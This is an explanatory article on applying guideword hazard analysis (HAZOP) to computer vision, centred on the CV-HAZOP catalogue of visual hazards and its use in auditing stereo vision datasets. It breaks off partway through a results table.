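# Guideword hazard analysis of computer vision and learned perception systems

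## Cameras, learned perception and guideword analysis

Guideword hazard analysis is a method for identifying in advance how a system could depart from what its designers intended. A group of experts divides a model of the system into parts, lists the parameters that describe each part, and combines every parameter with guidewords, which are short prompts such as "no", "more", "reverse" or "late". Each combination suggests a deviation, and the experts work out what it would mean in practice. Chemical engineers developed the method for pipes and vessels under the name hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Researchers have since applied it to computer vision, the extraction of information from images, and to the perception systems of automated vehicles and robots. One result is CV-HAZOP, a public catalogue of more than 900 situations that can degrade a vision system's performance, such as glare,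 occlusion and reflections.

### From light to world model

A car's forward camera takes an image as the car approaches a pedestrian at dusk. Light from the sky and a street lamp travels through air that may contain rain or fog and strikes the pedestrian's coat. Some of it reflects towards the car, perhaps by way of a wet road, and passes through the windscreen and then the lens, which focuses it on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during the exposure, and the electronics convert the amount into a number. Pre-processing then cleans up the numbers, for instance by merging a short and a long exposure to keep some detail in both the lamp and the shadows. Each of these steps can lose information about the scene, which later software can at best estimate.

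The numbers next enter a learned model, usually a neural network. Engineers adjust the network's internal settings on many example images until its answers match the labels people gave those images, rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. For each new image, the network outputs objects with their classes and positions, often with a confidence score such as "93% pedestrian". Many vehicles combine this output with radar, which measures radio echoes, and lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses. The combined estimate of the surroundings and the vehicle's own state is called the world model. Software called the planner uses it to choose the vehicle's path.

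Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that the planner has to treat the world model as the truth, because it has no other source to check the model against. Even a faultless planner will therefore drive into a pedestrian whom the world model omits (a false negative). The world model always differs somewhat from reality, since sensors have finite resolution and processing takes time, so the safety question is whether the differences are large enough to matter. A false positive, an obstacle that does not exist, can make a car brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. Misclassification has a subtler effect, because the vehicle predicts an object's motion partly from its assigned class. Molloy and McDermid cite the investigation of the fatal Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which misclassification was one of the factors.

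Cameras are cheap and capture fine detail, but they perform poorly in low light and handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas less well than human eyes do. Outright sensor failure has become rare. Learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data, and their confidence scores usually lack a sound statistical basis. A perception system can therefore fail dangerously even when no part is broken, and an analysis that looks only for broken parts will miss these failures.

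### The HAZOP method

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company. In the 1960s, managers at ICI often used "critical examination", a technique for questioning management decisions, and a production manager named Ken Gee tried it on the design of a new phenol plant. Trevor Kletz, the ICI safety adviser who later popularised HAZOP and is sometimes credited with inventing it, regarded Gee's exercise as the first recognisable HAZOP, according to Flavell-While in *Trevor Kletz*. Three people met three days a week for four months to carry it out, according to C&I's *Safety first* (2016).

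Accounts differ on when HAZOP began. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates its beginning to 1964 and the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) places its origin in the 1970s, which fits the method's spread better than its invention. Courses for outsiders began in 1974, shortly after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people, and the first published guide followed in 1977. HAZOP has long been used on more than pipework. The international guide, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes worked examples on an automatic train protection system and on emergency planning.

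A study first needs an accurate description of the system, which in a chemical plant is the diagram of pipes and instruments. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including designers and operating staff, under a leader who knows the method and is independent of the operator. The designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should behave. The leader then takes the team through the guidewords. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, whether the operator would notice, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If the safeguards are not enough, the team records a problem, names somebody to deal with it and moves on, because the meeting is meant only to find problems. After the last guideword, the team marks the pipe as finished on the diagram and turns to the next one.

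Mocellin and colleagues give a standard set of guidewords, which reads as follows for a fluid in a pipe.

| Guideword | General meaning | Flow in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intention happens | Nothing flows |
| More | Too much of a quantity | The flow rate is too high |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | The flow rate is too low |
| As well as | The intention happens, and something else too | Impurities travel with the fluid |
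| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Only part of the fluid arrives |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | The fluid runs backwards |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The wrong material flows |
| Early, late | The clock time is wrong | The transfer starts too soon or too late |
| Before, after | The order of steps is wrong | The transfer comes at the wrong point in the sequence |

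Suppose the pipe carries cooling water to a reactor. The parameter is flow, the guideword is "no", and the deviation is "no flow". A stopped pump or a closed valve could cause it. The reaction then runs out of control, the pressure in the vessel climbs too high and chemicals escape. Mocellin and colleagues advise the team to write down this worst case, as though the plant had no protection, before considering the alarm, the standby pump and the relief valve. Some combinations, such as "reverse temperature", make no sense, and a sensible team drops them. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to work through every guideword regardless.

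According to the New South Wales guidelines, guidewords lead the team to "explore every conceivable way" in which operation could deviate from the design. Mocellin and colleagues warn, however, that the formal structure gives practitioners a false sense of having covered everything. Their warning seems the safer guide, because a guideword ensures that somebody asks a question, but whether anyone can answer it depends on who is present.

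NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore energy safety regulator, notes two more specific weaknesses of the method. A section-by-section study may miss hazards that arise from interactions between sections, and HAZOP is less suitable for external events such as a ship striking a platform. Both weaknesses matter for cameras, because most of what causes them problems is external, and conditions such as dusk, rain and a dark coat can combine. Analysts can cover external events by including the surroundings in the model, as the CV-HAZOP team did by starting its model at the light source. Interactions are harder to cover, since the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of parts.

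Safety engineers can also use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) or fault tree analysis. FMEA starts with the ways each component could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts with a known bad outcome, such as a collision, and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues preferred HAZOP to both because it works for systems that analysts know little about at the outset, and because its guidewords provide a source of ideas that the other methods lack. They argued from the design of the methods, not from a trial of all three on the same vision system. Their argument is still reasonable, because a fault tree needs a bad outcome before the work can begin, and an FMEA needs a list of components with known ways of failing, which is hard to draw up for a network whose behaviour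 comes from training.

### Visual hazards, harm and triggering conditions

The word "hazard" has two meanings in this field. In safety engineering, it means a potential source of harm, and Molloy and McDermid describe hazards as undesirable situations that pose a risk to life. Zendel and colleagues use "visual hazard" more broadly, for an element or relation in a scene that is difficult for vision algorithms, much as an optical illusion is difficult for people. A mirror that confuses a depth camera in an empty laboratory is a visual hazard, even though it puts nobody in danger. Their analysis includes any circumstance that causes a loss of information, whether it arises in the light, the scene, the camera or the algorithm.

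The road vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), links the two meanings. It covers driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms and can behave dangerously without any fault. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance, whereas the older ISO 26262 series deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. The introduction to ISO 21448 singles out systems that use machine learning as ones where these insufficiencies matter.

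An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to prevent or handle foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, the insufficiency is the system's poor perception accuracy, and the hazardous behaviour is the braking. Harm follows only if the rest of the scenario allows it, for instance if the driver of a car close behind cannot stop.

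ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can start such a chain. That is about all one can say of a visual hazard taken from a general list, because the entry does not specify a vehicle, a scenario or anyone at risk. Some triggering conditions are also not visual hazards. For example, a driver may create one by switching on a highway function in a city street, and a study of light and lenses would not find it.

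The 2022 text is the first full edition and is still current, although its ISO catalogue page, *Road vehicles* (2022), marks it for revision. A second edition had reached the working-draft study stage on 3 July 2026, according to the project entry for ISO's *Road vehicles*.

### Why nobody can test every image

Engineers use verification to check that a system matches its specification, and validation to check that it is fit for its intended use, including in difficult conditions. A pedestrian detector could pass every verification test and still fail validation at night if whoever wrote its specification assumed daylight without saying so. Engineers rely more on validation for learned models because nobody explicitly specified the function the model should compute.

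To validate a vision algorithm, engineers run it on test images and compare its output with the ground truth, the reference answer for each image. Researchers use public benchmarks in a similar way to rank competing algorithms on a fixed set of images, but the aim of validation is to find the cases in which one algorithm fails. Zendel and colleagues hold that benchmark sets do not suit that purpose. Datasets also have their own biases. Zendel and colleagues cite work by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained classifiers to identify which dataset an image came from, which would be impossible if each dataset were a fair sample of the visible world.

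A vision system cannot be tested on every possible image. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each of which can take 256 values at 8 bits. That gives 256 to the power 307,200 possible images, or about 10 to the power 739,811. A computer that tested a billion images a second would need roughly 10 to the power 739,795 years. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would deliver, but the rest are still far too many to test.

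Software testers usually handle this difficulty with equivalence classes. They group the inputs that a program should treat alike and test one representative of each group. For a program that calculates tax, the groups can be income brackets. Nobody knows how to define such groups for images, because there is no mathematical description of all the pictures that show a tree, let alone of all those that do not show a car. Testers can instead use a list of visual hazards, which gives them a finite set of difficulties to look for in a dataset. The value of this method depends on the quality of the list.

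### Tasks and scores

Two vision tasks recur in the studies that use these lists. In stereo vision, two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and an algorithm looks for the same point in both images. A near point shifts more between the two images than a far one does. The shift, measured in pixels, is the disparity, and it gives the distance:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ disparity

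With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a point with a disparity of 50 pixels is 10 metres away, and one with a disparity of 5 pixels is 100 metres away. If the algorithm underestimates each disparity by one pixel, the estimated distances become 10.2 and 125 metres. Stereo matching depends on finding the same point in both images, so blank walls, repeating patterns and reflections cause errors. A common error measure is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than a set amount.

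In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car, person or sky. Researchers prefer to score it by intersection over union (IoU) rather than the share of correct pixels, because that share can be high even when the model does badly on small objects. For one class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the model and the ground truth assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image, and the model labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, of which 700 are right. The intersection is 700, the union is 1,200, and the IoU is 0.58. If the rest of the image is correct, 99.95% of all pixels have the right label.

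The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes, with each class counting equally however few pixels it has. It can still hide a serious weakness in one class. A model with an IoU of 0.98 on road and 0.58 on pedestrians has the same mean, 0.78, as a model that scores 0.78 on both.

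## How the CV-HAZOP catalogue was built

CV-HAZOP grew out of R3-COP, a robotics project in ARTEMIS, a European research programme on embedded computing. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) in Vienna wanted to test the vision software of robots and vehicles on computer-generated images, and AIT (2014) presented the resulting tool chain, VITRO, on a poster. VITRO renders test scenes and computes the ground truth for each image, which removes the need for hand labelling, but people still have to decide which scenes to render. The team expected the problems of earlier vision systems to recur in new ones, and chose HAZOP as a systematic way to collect experience of those problems.

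### Following the light

Vision in general has no equivalent of a chemical plant's pipe diagram, so Zendel and colleagues had to create one. Their model traces information from the scene to the algorithm's output, whereas earlier models of vision, such as the one David Marr published in 1982, start from human perception. They use "information" loosely, for data to which somebody has assigned a meaning, rather than in the mathematical sense that is measured in bits. The model can therefore show where a system loses information, but not how much.

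The model starts from an ideal scene that contains all the information the task requires. Light carries this information to the camera, and digital data carries it inside the system. The information can only deteriorate along the way, and any transition can reduce, erase, transform or blend it. Stray light and unwanted interactions between light and objects distort it. The sensor loses some of it when converting light into numbers, and the algorithm loses more through rounding and similar steps.

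The catalogue lists each hazard under the place where it first occurs, even though its effect appears only in the output. If light bounces between the elements of a lens and the algorithm reports the resulting ghost image as an object, the entry goes under the lens. The catalogue leaves out helpful interactions, such as a depth camera projecting a pattern onto a blank wall to have something to match. It includes their failures, such as interference between the patterns of two such cameras.

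Information theory and sampling theory were two of the three theories that shaped the 2015 version of the model. Information theory supplied the basic picture of a transmitter, added noise and a receiver. Sampling theory explains the errors that arise when a camera turns a continuous world into separate pixels and images. A camera can follow a regular change only if it takes more than two images per cycle. A lamp that flickers 50 times a second appears to flicker 10 times a second when filmed with short exposures at 30 images a second. Several entries in the catalogue concern an algorithm that treats such a false frequency as the real one.

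The third theory, the rendering equation, comes from computer graphics, where programs use it to compute what a virtual camera would see. James Kajiya published it in 1986. In words, for any point on a surface:

outgoing light = emitted light + sum over all directions of (incoming light × reflectance × cosine of the angle of incidence)

Parts of the model match these terms closely. Emitted light corresponds to the model's light sources, and reflectance to its objects. Incoming light may have come from another object, so the calculation loops, and the model contains the same loop. The standard equation has no term for fog because it assumes empty space between surfaces. The model adds a separate part for the air, water or other substance that the light crosses.

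The 2017 journal version of the paper, reprinted in Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), adds control theory as a fourth source. Control theory deals with systems that acquire information, process it and react to it. Its influence is the hardest to see, because the model stops at the algorithm's output and leaves out the reaction.

### Seven locations and 52 parameters

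The team divided the model into parts called locations. The 2014 poster shows five: light source, medium, object, sensor and algorithm. The published version has seven. Because light can bounce from one object to another, the team added "objects", in the plural, for effects that arise between objects. It also split the sensor into "optomechanics" (optics and mechanics) and electronics to keep each analysis manageable.

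The table lists parameters for each location, most of them from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the catalogue that later users annotated for their own project. It includes every parameter for the first four locations and examples for the other three.

| Location | What it covers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Sun, lamps, projectors | Number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam properties, wave properties |
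| Medium | What the light travels through | Transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties, particles |
| Object | A single thing in the scene | Position, size, orientation, complexity, level of detail, spectrum, texture, reflectance, transparency, wave properties |
| Objects | Relations between things | Number, positions, occlusion, shadowing, reflectance, transparency, wave properties |
| Optomechanics | Lens, housing and where the camera points | Field of view, viewing orientation, viewing position, transparency, aperture |
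| Electronics | Sensor and pre-processing | Exposure, resolution |
| Algorithm | Everything that interprets the image | Models of the world that the software uses |

The first four locations account for 30 of the 52 parameters, so more than half of the analysis concerns the world in front of the camera. But the model represents the whole algorithm as a single component, regardless of its internal workings.

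The choice of parameters limits the rest of the analysis. Too few parameters for a location will probably leave gaps, and too many make the team repeat itself and run out of time. The light-source parameters changed little during the project. The 2014 poster already has all eight, except that "beam width" later became the broader "beam properties".

### Seventeen guidewords

The team kept the first seven guidewords of the standard set, from "no" to "other than". In a model of information, "no" can also mean that something cannot be known. For example, "no intensity" means that a lamp is off, but "no position" means that the lamp's position is unknown. Without that position, an algorithm may mistake a shadow for an object because it cannot connect the shadow to its source.

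To these seven the team added five guidewords for space and five for time, counting a pair such as "close" and "remote" as one.

| Guideword | Prompts the analyst to consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where else | An unexpected place or direction | Light reaches the sensor from the side |
| Spatial periodic | A regular pattern in space | A lamp projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial aperiodic | An irregular pattern in space | An object has a random texture |
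| Close, remote | Unusual distance | A distant object looks too small |
| In front of, behind | Position relative to something else | One object hides another completely |
| Early, late | A departure from the schedule | The camera's iris opens too soon |
| Before, after | Steps in the wrong order | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Faster, slower | The wrong speed | An object moves unusually fast |
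| Temporal periodic | A regular change over time | A lamp flickers at 50 hertz |
| Temporal aperiodic | An irregular change over time | A lamp cuts out at random |

Two of the ten, "early, late" and "before, after", already belong to the standard set for chemical plants. These two pairs overlap in practice. For example, a light source that moves along its path too early appears in the checklist under "before".

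The periodic guidewords suit cameras particularly well. An analyst who applies "spatial periodic" to object positions will quickly think of fences and rows of identical windows, which confuse stereo matching. The analyst would be unlikely to think of them from "more" or "less".

### A year of interpretation

The catalogue's seven locations have 52 parameters in total, and combining each parameter with each of 17 guidewords gives 884 combinations. For each combination, an analyst wrote down at least one meaning, if it had any. The analyst then worked out the direct consequences for the vision system, which may be harmless in themselves, and the harm to its performance that could result. For example, "medium, particles, faster" means that particles move faster than the designers expected. This causes motion blur, and the resulting streaks hide parts of the scene, as heavy rain can do.

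In an article for *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work took nine computer vision experts one year. The 2015 paper names six contributors besides its four authors. Three worked at Siemens in Munich, and the others at an image-processing centre in Heidelberg, at the robotics institute Fraunhofer IPA and at AIT itself. Their backgrounds fit a robotics project. None of the six worked for a carmaker, although researchers have since used the catalogue mostly on road scenes.

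Unlike a classical HAZOP team, the CV-HAZOP analysts first worked separately on the same combinations, with at least three of them covering every location. Three analyses of each of the 884 combinations make 2,652, which helps explain why the work took a year. The analysts then compared and discussed their findings, removed duplicates and merged the rest into one list. Working separately prevents a confident colleague from steering everyone towards the same idea. It could also have shown how much the result depends on who does the analysis, but the paper does not report how often two analysts found the same hazard.

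A combination counted as meaningful if any one contributor could interpret it. This inclusive rule is sensible for a list meant to prevent oversights, though it also allows some strange entries. The merged list had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. For example, "more" applied to particles can mean that there are more of them or that they are larger.

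### The medium in full

The medium has five parameters. Transparency is the factor by which the medium dims light of each wavelength per unit of distance. Spectrum is the medium's colour, meaning the wavelengths it absorbs. Texture comes from variations in density, such as shimmering air over a hot road, and from surfaces, such as waves on water. Wave properties are polarisation, which is how the light waves are oriented, and coherence, which is how well they stay in phase. Particles are the droplets, dust or snowflakes that float in the medium or make it up.

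Because transparency works per unit of distance, its effect multiplies. Suppose the air lets through 98% of the light per metre. Then 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away arrives, 36% from 50 metres and 13% from 100 metres. Applying the guidewords in turn gives the following:

- **No transparency:** no light passes, and the camera cannot detect anything inside the medium.
- **More transparency:** the air is clearer than usual, so contrast rises, and parts of the image may be overexposed. An algorithm tuned to hazy images could make mistakes on a perfectly clear day.
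- **Less transparency:** the medium is optically thicker, so less light gets through. Contrast falls, the algorithm matches the wrong points, and the image may be underexposed. On a road, this usually means fog.
- **Remote transparency:** the loss grows with distance, so far objects become too faint to detect.

One foggy photograph can match half a dozen entries in the CV-HAZOP catalogue. The word "fog" appears under "particles, as well as", in an entry about particles the same size as the wavelength of light, but not in the entries for "less transparency". Fog droplets are typically at least ten times larger than that wavelength, so the entry describes fine haze better than road fog. The "more particles" entry also applies to fog, since particles scatter light and reduce visibility, which, according to the entry, can badly hamper stereo vision.

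The other parameters produce less obvious hazards. Smoke or dust can filter out some colours ("less spectrum"), and a detector may then fail because its training images were taken in unfiltered light. If the density of the medium varies irregularly ("spatial aperiodic texture"), a thick patch of mist can look like a solid object. Scattering polarises light more strongly over long distances ("remote wave properties"), so the colours seen through a polarising filter depend on the camera's orientation. A single snowflake very near the lens ("close particles") can cover a large part of the image, and the algorithm may mistake it for a real object.

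Fast particles leave streaks in an image. Slow particles are also a hazard, since they keep sharp outlines and a program that removes rain by averaging several images cannot get rid of them. An engineer who knows only about motion blur would be unlikely to list slow particles as a hazard.

In the annotated copy, the medium has 97 numbered rows, which cover only 53 of its 85 combinations. Particles account for 38 of the rows and the colour of the medium for six, so the analysts evidently had far more to report about particles than about colour.

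### Glare, occlusion and reflection

Every entry has a number, the hazard identifier (HID), followed by the location, parameter and guideword that produced it. The next columns give the meaning and its consequence. The last column, which describes the resulting problem for an algorithm, is titled "hazards" in the 2015 paper, "example" in the 2017 version and "risk" in the annotated copy. Four entries, slightly shortened, show the format.

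| HID | Location | Parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | Medium | Transparency | Less | The medium is optically thicker than expected | Less light passes through | Low contrast leads to mismatches |
| 481 | Object | Reflectance | As well as | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | Diffuse reflection with a highlight or glare | Glare disturbs object recognition |
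| 608 | Objects | Occlusion | More | More objects hide one another than expected | Fewer details are visible | Detection suffers from missing information |
| 706 | Objects | Reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer to the camera than expected | Reflections are larger | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for real |

The rule about first occurrence separates three problems that are commonly called glare but need different remedies. HID 481 covers the highlight on a partly polished surface, such as a car door with a dirty lower half. A light source in front of the camera, such as the low sun that drivers usually mean by glare, falls under "light sources, position, in front of" (HIDs 45 to 48). Those entries include overexposure, false rays and blooming, the spread of excess charge into neighbouring pixels. Ghost images inside the lens are listed under optomechanics.

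Occlusion is a parameter of the "objects" location and fills HIDs 606 to 640. "More" and "part of" give the expected cases, in which too little of a pedestrian is visible to the detector or the detector misclassifies the visible part. "No occlusion" is also listed, because a scene with nothing hidden may contain too much clutter for the algorithm to sort out or too many objects to process in time. "As well as" adds several layers of occlusion, where moving the camera brings an object out from behind one obstacle but leaves it behind another.

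The catalogue splits reflections between two locations. "Object" covers how shiny a surface is, and "objects" covers what one thing mirrors of another. Applying "reverse" to reflections between objects gives the case where the camera sees itself, and a robot might treat its own body as an obstacle. "No reflections" is a hazard for a system that relies on mirrors to see around corners. The split is imperfect because in HID 479, under "object", the algorithm also mistakes reflected objects for real ones, much as in HID 706.

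### Where the guidewords fit

Zendel and colleagues checked their work with a matrix that has one row for each location and one column for each guideword. Each cell gives the percentage of the location's parameters for which the guideword produced a meaning. "No", "more" and "less" reached 100% at every location. "Close" and "remote" scored 0% for the electronics, because an exposure time or a resolution can't be near or far from anything. Spatial guidewords also fit poorly with many of the algorithm's parameters.

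Guidewords about time fit the optomechanics and the medium less well. A fixed lens performs no timed actions, so "before" applies mainly to cameras that turn or zoom. In the annotated copy, the only medium entries for "before" and "after" concern wave properties.

The team found that even badly fitting combinations prompted ideas that would otherwise have been hard to find. For example, the guideword "after" ordinarily means that a step comes too late, which makes little sense for the colour of an object. One analyst read it as "after a certain age", and the resulting checklist entry covers objects whose colours have faded, a problem with old road signs. Similar entries cover ageing lamps and surfaces that lose their shine.

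The team wanted as many meaningful cells in the matrix as possible, which also made it tempting to include effects too small to matter. For a light source that moves faster than expected, the list includes relativistic effects and the Doppler shift, the change in colour caused by motion. Green light from headlamps approaching at 100 kilometres an hour shifts by about 0.00005 nanometres, which no vehicle camera could detect. Such entries do little harm, since anyone who adapts the catalogue to a task can delete them. But because of them, a filled cell shows only that someone found an entry for it, and the entry may not matter in practice.

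### From 947 entries to 1,470

According to Zendel, a 2013 paper contained a first sketch of the whole approach. The 2015 paper and its 2017 journal version both report 947 entries. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, put the number at about 1,500, and Zendel's 2023 thesis gives 1,470. By these counts, the catalogue grew by more than half within a few years.

Most of that growth probably comes from a change in how entries were counted. The 2017 version reports 947 entries but includes one with HID 1350. In the annotated copy, the numbers start at 0 and run without gaps, and the ten entries from the 2017 paper that can be compared have the same numbers there. If the full list follows the same pattern, it already had at least 1,351 rows at the time of the 2017 count. At most 119 rows could then have been added by 2023, and some of those may be the rest of the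 "algorithm" location.

The two counts can differ so much because the copy lists each consequence of a meaning in a separate row with its own HID. In the medium, the 97 rows contain about 67 different meanings, leaving out rows that only refer to another row. That is 1.4 rows per meaning, not far from the 1.6 you get by dividing 1,470 by 947. Other rows are partly blank, or have the word "MISSING" where the meaning should be. Some rows refer to entries that the copy doesn't contain. For example, HID 185 refers to "less intensity" of a light source, which has no row.

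For anyone using the catalogue to measure a dataset, 947 is therefore the better guide to the number of distinct hazards. A percentage of the 1,470 rows would give extra weight to hazards whose consequences the analysts happened to split across several rows.

The authors planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use to the list, and in *ERCIM News* they promised to maintain it and to moderate contributions from other researchers. In 2023, Zendel described the full list as freely available online. It is unclear whether AIT still hosts and maintains it in 2026, so anyone who cites an entry should quote its wording along with its HID.

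## Using the catalogue to audit test datasets

An audit compares a test dataset with the catalogue and records which visual hazards the dataset contains. It can reveal, for instance, that none of a dataset's thousand images were taken through a dirty lens. Zendel and colleagues published two such audits of stereo vision datasets, in 2015 and 2017.

### From a general list to a percentage

The auditors first state the task (what the vision system must produce) and the domain (the range of conditions in which it must work). These determine which catalogue entries are relevant. For example, entries about fog do not apply to a robot that operates only inside a warehouse.

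The auditors then ask of each catalogue entry whether the deviation can occur in the domain and whether the problem it causes would affect the task. They delete entries that fail either test and rewrite those that are too general to look for. Next, they search the dataset for an image that shows each remaining hazard and note the image's name beside the HID. An entry without an image is a gap in the dataset, and its wording can serve as a rough specification for a new test image.

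The share of entries with an image is the hazard coverage:

hazard coverage = relevant entries with at least one usable image ÷ all relevant entries

Zendel and colleagues call this percentage "a measure of completeness", but it compares the dataset only with the list, so a dataset could reach 100% and still lack every hazard missing from the catalogue. The percentage also depends on how strictly the list is filtered. A dataset that shows 60 hazards covers 60% of a list of 100 entries but 30% of a list of 200, so a stricter filter can double the score even if the dataset stays the same.

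### The first audit

For the 2015 audit, Zendel and colleagues chose a simple version of the stereo task. The algorithm had to compute a disparity for every pixel from two greyscale images taken at the same instant, without using earlier images. It had to work indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the catalogue, sorted the 947 entries. They judged 552 (58%) inapplicable and 289 (31%) relevant. They could not judge the other 106 (11%) because that required more background knowledge than the images supplied.

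The experts reworded about a fifth of the 289 relevant entries, divided the entries evenly among themselves and searched three datasets. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows road scenes filmed from a car.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Hazard coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 11.8% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 19.7% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26.3% |

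KITTI contains the most hazards of the three datasets, partly because it is the largest and partly because researchers can't control conditions on a street as they can in a room. Its images have motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. Size seems to have mattered less than one might expect, though, since Middlebury 2014 has about an eighth as many image pairs as KITTI but three quarters as many of the hazards.

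The three counts overlap to an unknown extent. The combined coverage is 26% if every hazard in the Middlebury sets also occurs in KITTI, and 58% if no hazard occurs in more than one dataset. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture or occlusion. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together.

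The experts marked hazards in only 62 of KITTI's 194 image pairs. The other 132 may also contain hazards, because the experts needed just one example of each and did not look for more. Checking all 289 entries against all 243 image pairs would have taken about 70,000 judgements.

### Rewriting the entries for stereo vision

An acknowledged weakness of the first audit was that each analyst had to interpret the general entries alone, so two analysts could look for quite different things under the same HID. For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues therefore refined the list before anyone searched. For every relevant entry, they agreed on a single description, as precise as possible, of what a test image must show, and they merged equivalent entries. They advise revising such a list again after its first use, because misunderstandings appear only when people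 try to apply it.

The team left out most of the hazards that involve time, since the algorithm would receive only one pair of images, and began with about 750 entries. Quick sorting cut these to 350. In discussion, the team then discarded cases too extreme for rooms and roads, along with many duplicates, which left a specialised checklist of 117 entries.

Four of them show how the rewriting changed the wording. The general wording comes from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* and from the supplement to the 2017 audit, which Zendel reprints in his thesis.

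| HID | General entry | Entry for stereo vision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no light source, and sensor noise may pass for an image | The image is highly underexposed, and noise makes up most of the data |
| 63 | A light source moves faster than expected, so its light is too weak | A long, thin lamp such as a neon tube creates an unusually long overexposed area |
| 481 | An object has shiny and dull surfaces, and glare disturbs recognition | A large glare spot hides different parts of the object in the left and right images |
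| 482 | An object has shiny and dull surfaces, and glare causes local overexposure | A large glare spot hides the same parts of the object in both images |

The new versions of HIDs 481 and 482 are better because they separate two stereo matching problems. When glare hides the same part of an object in both images, the algorithm has nothing to match there. When glare covers a different part in each image, the algorithm may match one bright spot with the other and calculate a wrong distance.

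An HID in a specialised checklist may stand for a different hazard from the one in the general catalogue. The general entry for HID 63 concerns a moving lamp, which a single pair of images can show only as a streak. For the specialised checklist, the team replaced it with a stationary lamp that looks like a streak, so a dataset can now satisfy HID 63 with a neon tube on a ceiling.

Many of the rewritten entries also mention epipolar lines. A point in the left image can match only points on one line in the right image, its epipolar line, so the algorithm searches only there. Two similar objects therefore cause confusion only if they lie on the same line. HID 6, for instance, requires a lamp and its mirror image on one epipolar line, whereas any visible reflection of a lamp would satisfy the general entry.

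This checklist covers only stereo vision in rooms and on roads. Anyone auditing railway or farm images would have to specialise the general catalogue again, although a finished checklist for a similar task can serve as a template. In 2023, Zendel described ongoing work to apply the risk analysis to lidar. He also described RailSem19, a dataset of 8,500 annotated railway scenes, which would be a natural subject for a railway audit.

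### Rules for the search

Zendel and colleagues started from a survey of 28 stereo datasets and selected those that were public, had ground truth and contained at least ten test images. The selected datasets formed five families. Middlebury and KITTI were included again, in more editions than before. HCI consists of difficult road scenes filmed with real cameras, Sintel comes from an animated film, and Freiburg contains computer-generated driving and animation. The team left out two very large new datasets for lack of time, and the "flying things" part of Freiburg because it was too chaotic for people to analyse in a reasonable time.

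At least two people analysed each dataset. They first looked through it for recurring themes and obvious difficulties, such as visible lamps, mirrors, large glare spots and transparent objects. Then they searched for an image to match each catalogue entry. The image had to fit the whole description, and ground truth had to exist where the hazard appeared. If several images qualified, the analysts preferred one that showed no other hazard. If there was none, they took the one with the strongest effect over the largest area.

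The affected area also had to be large enough to matter, and the team suggests 1/64 of the image as a guide. In a one-megapixel image, that is 15,625 pixels, or a 125-by-125-pixel square. A distant pedestrian may cover only 1,000 pixels, so a glare spot that hid only the pedestrian would not count. The threshold is sensible for stereo vision, where researchers usually average the error over the whole image, but for a pedestrian detector it would exclude some of the most dangerous cases.

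### What the 2017 audit found

The analysts made 76 accepted finds, 16 each in HCI, Freiburg and Sintel and 14 each in KITTI and Middlebury. Some hazards turned up in several families, so these finds represent 48 different entries, or 41% of the 117. No single family covered more than 14%. For 50 entries (43%), Zendel and colleagues report no coverage in any dataset. For the remaining 19 entries (16%), the analysts had candidate images but rejected all of them because ground truth was missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed.

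KITTI's coverage fell from 26% in the first audit to 12% in the second, even though the second also included a newer edition of KITTI. It fell because the team had merged and rewritten the catalogue entries and become stricter about what counted as a find. Coverage figures can therefore be compared only within one audit.

The supplement lists every accepted and disputed image, so readers can count the entries by location. That count gives 47 entries found, 21 disputed and 49 without any candidate, which differs slightly from the paper's totals.

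| Location | Entries | Found | Disputed images only | No candidate |
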